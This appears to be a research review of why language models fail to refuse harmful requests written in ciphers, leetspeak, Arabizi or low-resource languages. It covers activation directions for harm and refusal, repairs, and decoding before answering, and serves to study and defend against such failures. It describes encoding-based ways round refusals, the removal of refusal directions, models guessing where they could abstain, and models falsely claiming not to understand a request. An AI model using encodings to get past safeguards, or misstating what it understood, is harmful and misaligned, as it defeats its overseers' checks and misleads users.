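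A short message in a simple cipher can also be impossible to decode with certainty. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a small model to solve puzzles in which every letter stands for another. The model often made five or more errors on texts shorter than about 30 characters, which fits a known result in cryptography that texts this short usually have more than one possible solution. By about 75 characters, more than 90% of the model's solutions had at most one error.

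In the message "Meet me at the XQJ", an unknown letter substitution hides only the last word. Its three letters are all different, so it could be "bar", "pub", "gym" or "spa". If these are the only candidates and are equally likely, each has a one in four chance of being right.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p* points, then:

expected score for guessing = ¼ × 1 − ¾ × *p*

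Now suppose an earlier message mentioned drinks, which leaves only "bar" and "pub". With this better partial reading, a guess is right half the time. The table gives the expected score for guessing in both situations. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Four candidates | Two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | −6.50 | −4.00 |

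If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always scores better on average than abstaining, and the advantage grows as the model understands more of the message. Yet even when the model has narrowed the meaning to two candidates, half of its guesses would send somebody to the wrong place. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, guessing among four candidates scores worse on average than abstaining, and guessing between two scores the same.

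Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *c* of being right then has an expected score for answering of *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. Testers can repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

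Most tests have no such penalty. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores will tend to encourage guessing. This argument about incentives does not show how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmark scores.

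Safety tests can create a similar incentive. For example, the grading model that Aziz, Hanif and Koto used does not count a clarifying question as a refusal. That is reasonable for measuring refusals, but if developers trained models to raise this score, they would discourage clarifying questions, which are a sensible reply to a request the model only partly understands.

### When "don't know" is an allowed answer

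*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) gave models an explicit way to admit uncertainty. The task comes from malware analysis, where security staff search suspicious programs for clues such as the Internet addresses they contact. The researchers hid an address in each of 336 harmless programs and made 12 more versions of each, using concealment methods that ranged from simple rewriting to encryption.

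Five models had to say whether each program contained an address. They could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and had to give the address if they answered "yes". Every program contained one, so every "no" was wrong.

| Model | Answered "yes" | Address correct, when "yes" | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.5% | 99.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
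| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 87.7% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 35.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Command-R7B | 22.8% | 100% | 14.5% |

Four of the models found the address in nearly all the unencrypted versions of the programs and almost none of the encrypted ones. The encrypted programs included the key, so the address was recoverable in principle. When the models failed to find it, they mostly answered "no" instead of "don't know". Only Command-R7B, the weakest at reading the programs, often answered "don't know", and it still answered "no" far more often.

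A model may answer "no" partly because of how it interpreted the question, since an encrypted address does not look like an address. But a security analyst who relied on that answer would wrongly conclude the program was clean. Giving a model the option to abstain is evidently not enough to make it abstain.

Invented addresses were rarer. Of the 225 false answers that Morales and colleagues list, 206 were the private network address 192.168.17.101. Nearly all of these must have come from Gemini, because the other four models gave only about 15 false answers between them. Morales and colleagues suggest that models fall back on a plausible default when they cannot decode a program, since private addresses are common in training text about security.

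Gemini's invented addresses may instead be a product of partial comprehension. Five of the 13 versions, or 38.5% of the programs, had no encryption, and Gemini reportedly answered "yes" to all of those. According to the published totals, it also answered "yes" 38.5% of the time overall, so few if any of the invented addresses can have come from encrypted programs. Most would have come from versions in which it could tell that an address was present but misread it, and a repeated decoding mistake could produce the same wrong address many times. This is uncertain, however, because the totals do not match the detailed results for every model.

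Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to measuring honesty at several levels of decoding difficulty. But it tested models from about 2024 on a search task in computer code, so its results may not apply to current models reading ordinary messages. None of these studies measured how all four honesty behaviours change as a message gets harder to read. It is therefore unknown whether models are least honest when they understand part of a message or none of it.

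### Telling an error from deception

A false decoding is an error if the model had no better reading, but it may be deception if the model had worked out the correct meaning and gave a different one to mislead the user. The reply alone is rarely enough to tell which happened, though other evidence can help.

The most basic check is to have the model decode the same text as its only task. Mistral 7B misread 97% of the Base64 requests in Maddula's study, so the simplest explanation for the tasks it invented is that it could not read the requests. Without a separate decoding test, that explanation is likely but not certain.

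Repeating the question can reveal guesswork. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. A model that was hiding the right answer would have little reason to vary its answers. But a consistent answer does not prove knowledge, as Gemini's repeated address shows.

Some false decodings contradict the encoded text. In "Ubj ner lbh?", the letter *b* comes second in both the first and last words. The correct plaintext, "How are you?", has an *o* in both places. The false decoding "Who are you?" has an *h* in one and an *o* in the other, which is impossible if each letter always has the same replacement. Shen and Smith found that large language models often break this rule when they solve letter-substitution puzzles. Checking for such contradictions exposes these false decodings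 without access to the plaintext, but does not show why the model made the mistake.

Testers could check whether a model is falsely claiming not to understand harmful messages by also giving it harmless ones that are equally hard to decode. If it decodes the harmless messages but says it cannot read the harmful ones, it is probably refusing and giving a false reason. The false claim might still prevent harm, but it would mislead anyone trying to measure what the model can read.

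Comparing a model's claims about what it understood with its results on a comprehension test requires similar conditions for both tasks. A model could truthfully say that it did not understand a message, then identify its meaning from four options in a test like Bin Safi's.

Examining the inside of the model could provide stronger evidence. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain information about whether its answer is likely to be correct. If researchers could read the correct plaintext from the activations while the model gave a different one, the false answer could no longer be explained by an inability to decode. They would still have to show that the model used the correct reading to choose its reply, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does.

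## Why a meaning the model can recover may not trigger refusal

The models in Bin Safi's study refused only 18% of the rewritten requests whose meaning they could identify in a multiple-choice test. If one of these requests asked for a guide to cheating in online exams, a model might fail to refuse it for any of three reasons, and each would need a different fix.

| Explanation | What happens inside the model | Expected reply | Likely repair |
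|---|---|---|---|
| Missing representation | The model never registers that the request is harmful | Help with cheating, or text about something else | More training on the language or encoding |
| Miscalibrated threshold | The model registers the harm, but too weakly to trigger refusal | Help with cheating | A lower threshold |
| Meaning not recovered in ordinary use | The model could work out the meaning but does not do so when it replies | Text about something else | Decoding the text before answering |

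The reply alone often fits more than one explanation, so researchers also examine the model's activations.

### How activations represent encoded text

For each token, a model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each of the model's several dozen layers updates these numbers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token. A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a map, and a longer list is a point in a space with more dimensions.

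Researchers can also use a technique called the *logit lens*, which skips the remaining layers and shows which word the model would produce from its activations at an earlier layer. Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used it on small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote "water" in leetspeak, the English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32, and the letters changed to leetspeak only in the last two layers. When models converted enciphered words into English, each English word appeared whole instead of letter by letter. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, found a similar pattern in a larger model they had trained to write its reasoning in a letter-shift cipher. The English words were easiest to read in the intermediate to late layers.

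When a model handles an encoding well, its activations can therefore contain the meaning in much the same form as for English, which should make it easier for its safety training to take effect. But Gross and colleagues used the logit lens only on tasks the models had got right, and Fang and Marks studied models writing in a cipher, not reading one. The activations may be quite different when a model only partly understands what it reads.

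Gross and colleagues also compared average activations for 10 ciphers and 16 languages in two Llama models. The ciphers formed a cluster, and some languages that are rare online, such as Amharic and Kalaallisut, were closer to it than French or German were. The models may process ciphers and unfamiliar languages in related ways, or the two may be close only because both are rare in the training data.

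### Scoring a request for harmfulness

To find a *harmfulness direction*, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations at the same point in each. They then average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of that difference

Dividing by the length makes *v* exactly one unit long. A new request with activations *h* gets a harmfulness score by *projection*, which measures how far it lies along the direction:

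score = *h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + …

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token. Two harmful plaintext requests have activations (7, 10) and (9, 8), which average (8, 9). Two harmless ones have (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages is (6, 8), and dividing it by its length, √(6² + 8²) = 10, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The first harmful request scores 7 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 12.2. Suppose also that the model refuses any request that scores above 7.

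| Request | Activations | Score | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, harmful | (7, 10) | 12.2 | Yes |
| Plaintext, harmful | (9, 8) | 11.8 | Yes |
| Plaintext, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2 | No |
| Plaintext, harmless | (3, 0) | 1.8 | No |
| Unfamiliar language, harmful | (4, 4) | 5.6 | No |
| Unfamiliar language, harmful | (6, 2) | 5.2 | No |
| Unfamiliar language, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | No |
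| Unfamiliar language, harmless | (2, 0) | 1.2 | No |

In the unfamiliar language, both harmful requests still score well above the harmless ones, but the model refuses neither harmful request. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 would fix this. Adding 3*v* to the activations would also work, because it raises every score by 3 and takes only the harmful requests past 7. If the representation were missing, the harmful and harmless scores would be mixed together and no threshold would separate them.

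A common measure of separation is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example it is 1 in both languages, so it does not show that refusal has failed in one of them. Real models have no explicit threshold, but they often refuse roughly as if they had one.

Harmfulness and refusal are different, although the same calculation can capture either. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a *refusal direction* in 13 open chat models. Removing it from the activations suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), what the calculation captures depends on where in the prompt researchers record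 the activations. Activations at the end of the user's message mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

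### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested whether three real models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) show the pattern in the worked example, using harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). From high- to low-resource languages, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3%, and Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%.

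They then calculated a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages alone and used it to score requests in the others. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all, including several where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and the lower-resource languages needed more of it. From this they argue that the models often detect the harm but fail to refuse.

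The results show that some relevant signal was present, but they are weaker evidence that the models recognised harm. The harmless requests came from a general collection of everyday instructions, such as listing the benefits of yoga. A model that had recovered only the topic could tell a request about bombs from one about yoga, but it might not be able to tell a request for help cheating in an exam from one for help revising for it. The high AUC is therefore compatible with partial comprehension.

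The direction may also partly measure refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto recorded activations at the final token, where *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found mainly a refusal signal. If so, the lower scores in low-resource languages are partly another measurement of models refusing less in those languages.

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, but they may not have answered the other 90% properly, because irrelevant and garbled replies do not count as refusals. Some of the harmful requests they did not refuse may also have received irrelevant replies.

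### Recalibration as a repair

If the harm signal is present but too weak, a few examples in the target language might be enough to correct for the shift. The repair that Aziz, Hanif and Koto propose leaves the model's weights unchanged and works in three steps:

1. They combine the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages into a set of ten scores for each request.
2. They train a simple classifier on these scores, using high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, and set its threshold on the same data.
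3. When a new request arrives, the classifier labels it. If the label is "harmful", the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. If it is "harmless", the system removes that direction.

The outcome measure is the harm gap, which they call selectivity. The table gives its average over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Repair with high-resource data only | Repair with target-language examples |
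|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the target-language examples, the repaired models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, a gap of 54.5 percentage points. The unmodified models already had a gap of 34.0 points, so the repair widened it by about 20. Two existing methods of adjusting activations, given the same data, did not widen the gap. CAST left it almost unchanged on average, at 33.6 points, and AdaSteer reduced it to 6.8 by refusing 52.8% of harmless requests.

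The repair also worked on harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers had written or checked, raising refusal rates from 6–16% to 60–89%. Its effect on general ability is less clear. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, but in the low-resource languages they started at only 23–35%, and guessing would give about 25%, so the models had little measurable ability to lose.

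An effective repair does not prove that a miscalibrated threshold caused the problem. The system uses a separate classifier to detect harm, then adds a direction that pushes the model towards refusal, which could help whatever the original cause was. The cases it failed to fix are more informative. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining non-refusals were requests the classifier wrongly labelled harmless, and a better threshold could fix many of these. In Qwen, 68% were requests the classifier correctly labelled harmful, but adding the direction still did not make the model refuse.

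Qwen's results in Amharic are the clearest case. The classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests, but the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests after the direction was added. Qwen may be bad at writing refusals in Amharic, and a garbled refusal would not be counted as one.

### When the harm signal is weak or absent

In an earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put more weight on poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in languages other than English. They found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel, and attributed the remaining failures to this poor separation.

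In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended this work to Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, using Qwen2.5-14B. She measured separation with the *silhouette score*, which compares each request's closeness to its own group with its closeness to the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are tight and distinct, and near 0 when they overlap. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused before and after she added the English refusal direction.

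| Language | Silhouette score | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 95 | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 75 | 99 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 8 | 57 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 12 | 59 |

Tajik and Bashkir have the weakest separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and the English refusal direction restored refusal only partly, as the missing-representation account predicts. But a low silhouette score does not rule out a usable harm signal. Activations contain thousands of numbers, most of which vary for reasons unrelated to harm. Harmful and harmless prompts can therefore overlap heavily across all of them even if a single direction separates the prompts well, so Ivanova's silhouette scores and the high AUCs that Aziz, Hanif and Koto report can both be right. The partial recovery is also consistent with a larger shift in the activations that needs a larger correction.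 In Bashkir, the refusal direction was unrelated to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, but resembled it more in later layers. Ivanova's study covers one model, and nobody with native proficiency checked the translations.

The evidence for a missing representation is stronger with ciphers that a model cannot read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested *probes*, small classifiers that detect signs of harm in a model's activations, on five such ciphers. The probes' AUC was between 0.57 and 0.67, not far above guessing. After the researchers trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probes detected harm reliably without being retrained, so the signal had been missing because the model could not read the text.

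When models can partly or mostly read an encoding, the signal seems to survive in a weaker form. Zhang and colleagues calculated a harm direction from plaintext requests, and it separated harmful from harmless encoded versions of those requests almost perfectly in all four of their models. They then noticed that using the same requests for both steps was a mistake. When a model can decode a text, its activations for the encoded version are close to those for the plaintext, so the scores could reflect which request it was instead of whether it was harmful. On requests left out of the calculation, separation fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below the level for plaintext. Aziz, Hanif and Koto avoided this mistake by using separate test requests.

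### Signals below the threshold

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) argue in *Minionese* that the signal is weak in some languages and missing in others. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by amount of training text. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure, such as a letter inciting violence against a group and a letter encouraging peace towards it. A model cannot tell such pairs apart by topic alone.

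In the three better-resourced tiers, probes separated the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers on, even in languages where refusal was rare. Ifebi and colleagues call this *subthreshold activation*, meaning that the model contains a signal of harm that is too weak to trigger refusal. In the lowest tier the signal deteriorated, and for Yoruba and Zulu the probes performed close to chance in the late layers.

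The Yoruba result seems to contradict Aziz, Hanif and Koto, who tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen and found usable separation in Yoruba. The matched pairs in this test may explain the difference, because a model that recovers only the topic would do well on their test and badly on this one. The results may also differ because Aziz, Hanif and Koto measured earlier layers.

The evidence for a simple threshold is mixed. If a stronger harm signal leads to a stronger refusal signal, the two should be positively correlated across languages. They were in Qwen (r = 0.53), but the correlation was negative in Llama (r = −0.68) and Aya (r = −0.79). Ifebi and colleagues also set the threshold at 0.95 throughout, so their classification of failures depends on that choice. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether the internal patterns cause the behaviour.

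They also claim that the model's internal representation of harm collapses when requests in languages such as Chinese or Hindi are romanised. Their evidence for this is mainly behavioural. Llama failed to refuse 97% of romanised Chinese requests and 99% of romanised Hindi ones, but the internal measurements that they label by type of input all come from ordinary translations rather than romanised text.

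Those percentages overstate the harm and are better read as an upper limit on harmful help, because Ifebi and colleagues count every non-refusal as a success for the attacker. They filter out incoherent replies, but the filter checks only the reply's language, whether its characters are valid and whether it has at least 20 of them. If a model answered a request about weapons with a soup recipe in English, the reply would pass and count as a safety failure. Most of the off-topic text in Bin Safi's study would probably have passed too.

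Some of the romanisation figures are also inconsistent. Qwen's reported failure rate on romanised Yoruba is 0%, 38 points below English, so its English rate should be 38%. But its reported rate on romanised Russian is 48 points below English, which is only possible if the English rate is at least 48%. Yoruba is also normally written in Latin letters, so romanising it should change little, yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of requests in ordinary Yoruba and none in romanised Yoruba. These discrepancies make the romanisation results hard to rely on, however the responses were scored.

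### Which refusals depend on the native-script direction

Bin Safi asked what produces the refusals that remain when a request is rewritten. Bin Safi calculated the refusal direction from requests in the native script (Arabic for Arabizi, ordinary English for leetspeak), removed it from a model's activations on rewritten requests it had refused, and counted how many refusals turned into compliance. Removing a random direction of the same size never turned a refusal into compliance. The table also gives engagement with rewritten requests in the main experiment, which Bin Safi uses as a sign of how much the model reads.

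| Model and rewriting | Engagement | Refusals tested | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B, leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Bin Safi sees two patterns. When models read little of the rewritten text, as with Arabizi, their refusals depend on the native-script direction, so the refusal mechanism is intact but most requests never trigger it. When models read a lot of the text, as with leetspeak, that direction accounts for few of the refusals, so something else must produce the rest.

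The two groups differ less clearly than this suggests. Gemma-3-27B is in the low-reading group, but it engaged with as much Arabizi as the high-reading models did with leetspeak. The samples are also too small to clearly distinguish its 45% from Gemma-2-9B's 29%. All the low-reading cases are Arabizi and both high-reading cases are leetspeak, so the difference between the groups could come from the type of rewriting.

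Llama-3.2-3B may not belong in the high-reading group. It engaged with leetspeak only by refusing, and when asked to decode the requests, it reached an average character similarity of only 0.54. It may have refused because the text looked strange. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, and that safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals due to inability or an unclear request. If Llama was refusing text it could not read, removing a direction tied to harm would have little effect.

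It is also unclear how large the drop on leetspeak was. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the English direction eliminated only 22% to 30% of refusals even in ordinary English. In Gemma-2-9B, it eliminated 93.5% of refusals in ordinary English when Bin Safi detected refusals by their wording, but 26% in a separate test that used a grading model and slightly different settings. The 29% on leetspeak is far below the first Gemma figure but slightly above the second.

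### An inconclusive attempt to locate the failure

*Activation patching* can show where in a model something goes wrong. Researchers copy activations from a run that worked into one that failed and check whether the behaviour recovers. Bin Safi did this one layer at a time, copying final-token activations from the native-script version of a request into the run on its rewritten version. For comparison, Bin Safi also copied activations from an unrelated harmful request.

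If the model had lost the meaning of the particular request at that point, the matching activations should restore refusal much better than the unrelated ones. Bin Safi decided in advance that an advantage of at least 25 percentage points would confirm this and one below 10 would count against it. At the layer where the matching activations worked best, the advantage was below 10 points in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and rewriting, and between 10 and 25 in the other three. Choosing the layer with the largest advantage instead produced two confirmations, but one was based on only ten requests and the other on four.

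Activations from any harmful request restored refusal about equally well. They may have carried a general signal to refuse, which would fit the finding that activations at the end of the prompt mainly reflect refusal. The test therefore cannot show whether the model recovered the meaning of the rewritten request, or where it lost that meaning.

Bin Safi also used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations into simpler features. The native and rewritten versions of a request shared between 21% and 54% of their 100 strongest features, compared with 59% to 77% for two paraphrases in the same script. Harmless requests changed as much as harmful ones, so rewriting seems to disrupt the model's representation of the whole text rather than its representation of harm in particular.

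### Weighing the three accounts

A missing representation best explains why a model fails to refuse requests in ciphers it cannot read at all, and perhaps in the lowest-resource languages. It is a less useful explanation when the model recovers some of the meaning, because the model then usually has some harm signal too.

A miscalibrated threshold best explains cases where a model gives harmful answers it would not have given in English, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's answers in African languages. This does not explain why Bin Safi's models mostly wrote about something else, because a model that understood a request but failed to refuse it should have answered it.

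The off-topic replies suggest that those models did not recover the meaning in ordinary use, even though they could often identify it when asked. A pilot in *How Alignment Routes* (2026) is consistent with this. It gave Qwen3-8B eight politically sensitive prompts in cipher, and the model's internal signal for sensitive topics stayed close to its level for harmless prompts. In the paper's cipher tests, the model mostly treated the text as a puzzle to solve. But eight prompts are very few, and political sensitivity is not the same as harm. A better test would measure the harmfulness score of the same request both in ordinary chat and when the model has to state what the request means. If this account is right, the score should be higher when the model has to state the meaning. None of these studies made that comparison.

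These accounts can also be true together, because partial comprehension could lower the harmfulness score. In the worked example, harmful plaintext requests scored 12 on average and harmless ones scored 2. If partial comprehension raises a harmful request's score only a third of the way from 2 to 12, the request scores about 5.3. That is below the refusal threshold of 7 but above every harmless request, which is the pattern Aziz, Hanif and Koto found.

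Lowering the threshold would then restore refusals without improving comprehension, but it might also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If the model has recovered only that a message is about cheating in exams, a teacher who asks how to prevent cheating may get the same score as a student who asks how to cheat. The harmless requests that Aziz, Hanif and Koto used were mostly on unrelated topics, so their 12.7% refusal rate may understate how often requests like the teacher's would be refused.

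Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of closed models, so this evidence comes mainly from open ones. Gemma-3-27B, the largest open model Bin Safi tested, gave specific harmful help with Arabizi requests more often than the smaller ones did. A failure to act on harm may therefore matter more, relative to the other explanations, as models' comprehension improves.

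## What changes when the model decodes the text before answering

If a model can decode a request but does not normally do so, an obvious remedy is to make it write out the decoded text before it answers. For example, a model asked in romanised Hindi for a guide to cheating in online exams could first rewrite the request in Devanagari. It could then respond to ordinary Hindi, which its safety training is far more likely to have covered, and would no longer have to decode and judge the request in a single step.

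### Sending the model its own decoding

Bin Safi tested this remedy on five small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each pair of scripts. Each model received every request in three ways:

1. The model gets the request in Arabizi, ITRANS or leetspeak and replies.
2. The model first converts the request to its native script. A program then sends the model's own output back to it as a new request, and the model replies to that.
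3. The model gets the original request in Arabic, Hindi or English. This shows how often it would refuse if its decoding were perfect.

Each cell gives the percentage of requests refused as rewritten, then after self-decoding, with the native-script figure in brackets.

| Model | Arabizi | ITRANS | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 26 → 32 (98) | 34 → 86 (100) | 58 → 84 (98) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48 → 54 (98) | 56 → 78 (98) | 88 → 88 (98) |
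| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 → 20 (82) | 32 → 66 (84) | 74 → 42 (98) |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 → 0 (94) | 14 → 44 (90) | 20 → 30 (100) |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 → 16 (94) | 30 → 62 (92) | 16 → 50 (100) |
| Average | 22 → 24 (93) | 33 → 67 (93) | 51 → 59 (99) |

With self-decoding, refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and rewriting. The best result was Gemma-3-4B's on ITRANS, where refusal rose from 34% to 86%, closing 79% of the gap to the 100% rate in native script. But on average, self-decoding worked well only on ITRANS and made almost no difference on Arabizi.

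Decoding quality explains part of this. The models converted ITRANS more accurately than Arabizi. Across all 15 combinations, the share of the gap closed rose with the character similarity between the decoding and the correct text (r = 0.62). The correlation is still about 0.58 without Llama's leetspeak result, which is an extreme outlier. But similarity is only a rough guide. Gemma-2-9B reached a similarity of 0.80 on Arabizi and closed only 12% of the gap, whereas Qwen3-8B reached 0.76 on leetspeak and closed 40%.

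The four combinations that did not improve have different explanations. Gemma-2-9B already refused 88% of leetspeak requests, which left room for only five more refusals. Its decodings were nearly perfect (0.97), so poor decoding cannot explain the lack of improvement. The two Qwen models lost one and three refusals out of 50 on Arabizi. Those losses could easily be chance, as could the two Gemma models' gains of three.

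Llama-3.2-3B's fall from 74% to 42% on leetspeak is too large to dismiss. Its decodings had an average similarity of 0.54, so many of them probably had little to do with the original requests. Some may have been refusals to decode, which the program would have sent back as if they were requests. And if Llama had been refusing leetspeak because it looked strange, decoding would have removed its reason to refuse.

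The extra refusals mostly made the replies more appropriate. They could not prevent much harm because replies to the rewritten requests rarely contained specific harmful content in the first place. Bin Safi used only harmful requests here, so the effect on the harm gap is unknown. Self-decoding could also help people with harmless questions by giving the model a readable version to answer, but nobody has measured this with the same procedure.

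The model's second input contains no encoded text, so the experiment confirms that these models' safeguards work on ordinary writing when the decoding is good enough. It does not show whether a model would also refuse if it decoded and answered in a single reply.

### Decoding inside the reasoning

*Reasoning models* write out a chain of thought before their final answer, so they can decode a message there without being told to. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series models, starting with o1, to use this reasoning for safety. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then put written safety rules in the system prompt and collected replies whose reasoning referred to them. It trained the model on these replies without the rules in the prompt, so the model had to learn the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a grading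 model with access to the rules scored the answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked o1 how an adult website could take payments that the police couldn't trace. The question was written in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the whole question into English, noted that the user wanted to avoid the police, and compared the request with the rules. It then refused.

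Here o1 carried out, within one reply, the sequence that Bin Safi imposed from outside. But this is a single chosen example in a cipher that is common online, and o1 decoded it fully. A refusal that depends on complete decoding would be less reliable for messages with unlikely wording, which o1 decoded much less accurately.

Reasoning also uses output tokens, so a model can reach its output limit before it answers, as apparently happened to GPT-OSS 20B in Maddula's Base64 test.

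### Does reasoning change the decision?

A model might effectively settle on an answer before it writes out a careful-looking analysis. If so, decoding a request in the reasoning could come too late to change that answer.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning affects refusal in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five final answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning influences refusal.

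They then looked for when the outcome became fixed, using prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times. In a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

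Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written anything informative. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. Some chains swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the final answer.

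Turning reasoning on did not change the usual outcome for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome did change, three of the four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, so no model improved on both kinds.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both sets of results would make sense if a chain of thought influenced the outcome mainly through its opening. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B also comes from 32 prompts chosen because the reasoning affected the outcome, while Ri and colleagues measured thousands of prompts, including many whose outcome was certain from the start.

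Neither study used encoded text, and there is good reason to expect a different result with it. A model has processed the full meaning of a plaintext request by the time it starts to reason. Ri and colleagues' probes were weak through most of the prompt and became accurate only near its end. The meaning of a request in cipher may not be available until the model has decoded it, which could take well over the first fifth of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the final answer was harder to predict from early activations when the question was difficult, and decoding a cipher is difficult.

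An early decision about whether to comply would be more worrying with encoded text than with plain text, because the model could base it only on the text's appearance and whatever it understood before decoding. For example, the model might start treating the text as a puzzle and continue to do so after the harmful request appears in its reasoning. Researchers could cut off the reasoning just before and just after the decoded request appears to see whether the refusal rate changes.

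Reminding a model about safety while it reasons is a poor substitute for decoding, because a reminder makes the model more cautious without giving it any information about what the user wants. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert such reminders. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the methods cut harmful compliance from 71% to 31–38%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 44–49%.

### Refusing to decode

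A safeguard can also act too early, by stopping the model from decoding the text at all. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) distinguish refusing to decode a harmful text from decoding it and then responding safely, and argue for the latter. Decoding a harmful instruction does not carry it out, and whoever encoded it already knows what it says.

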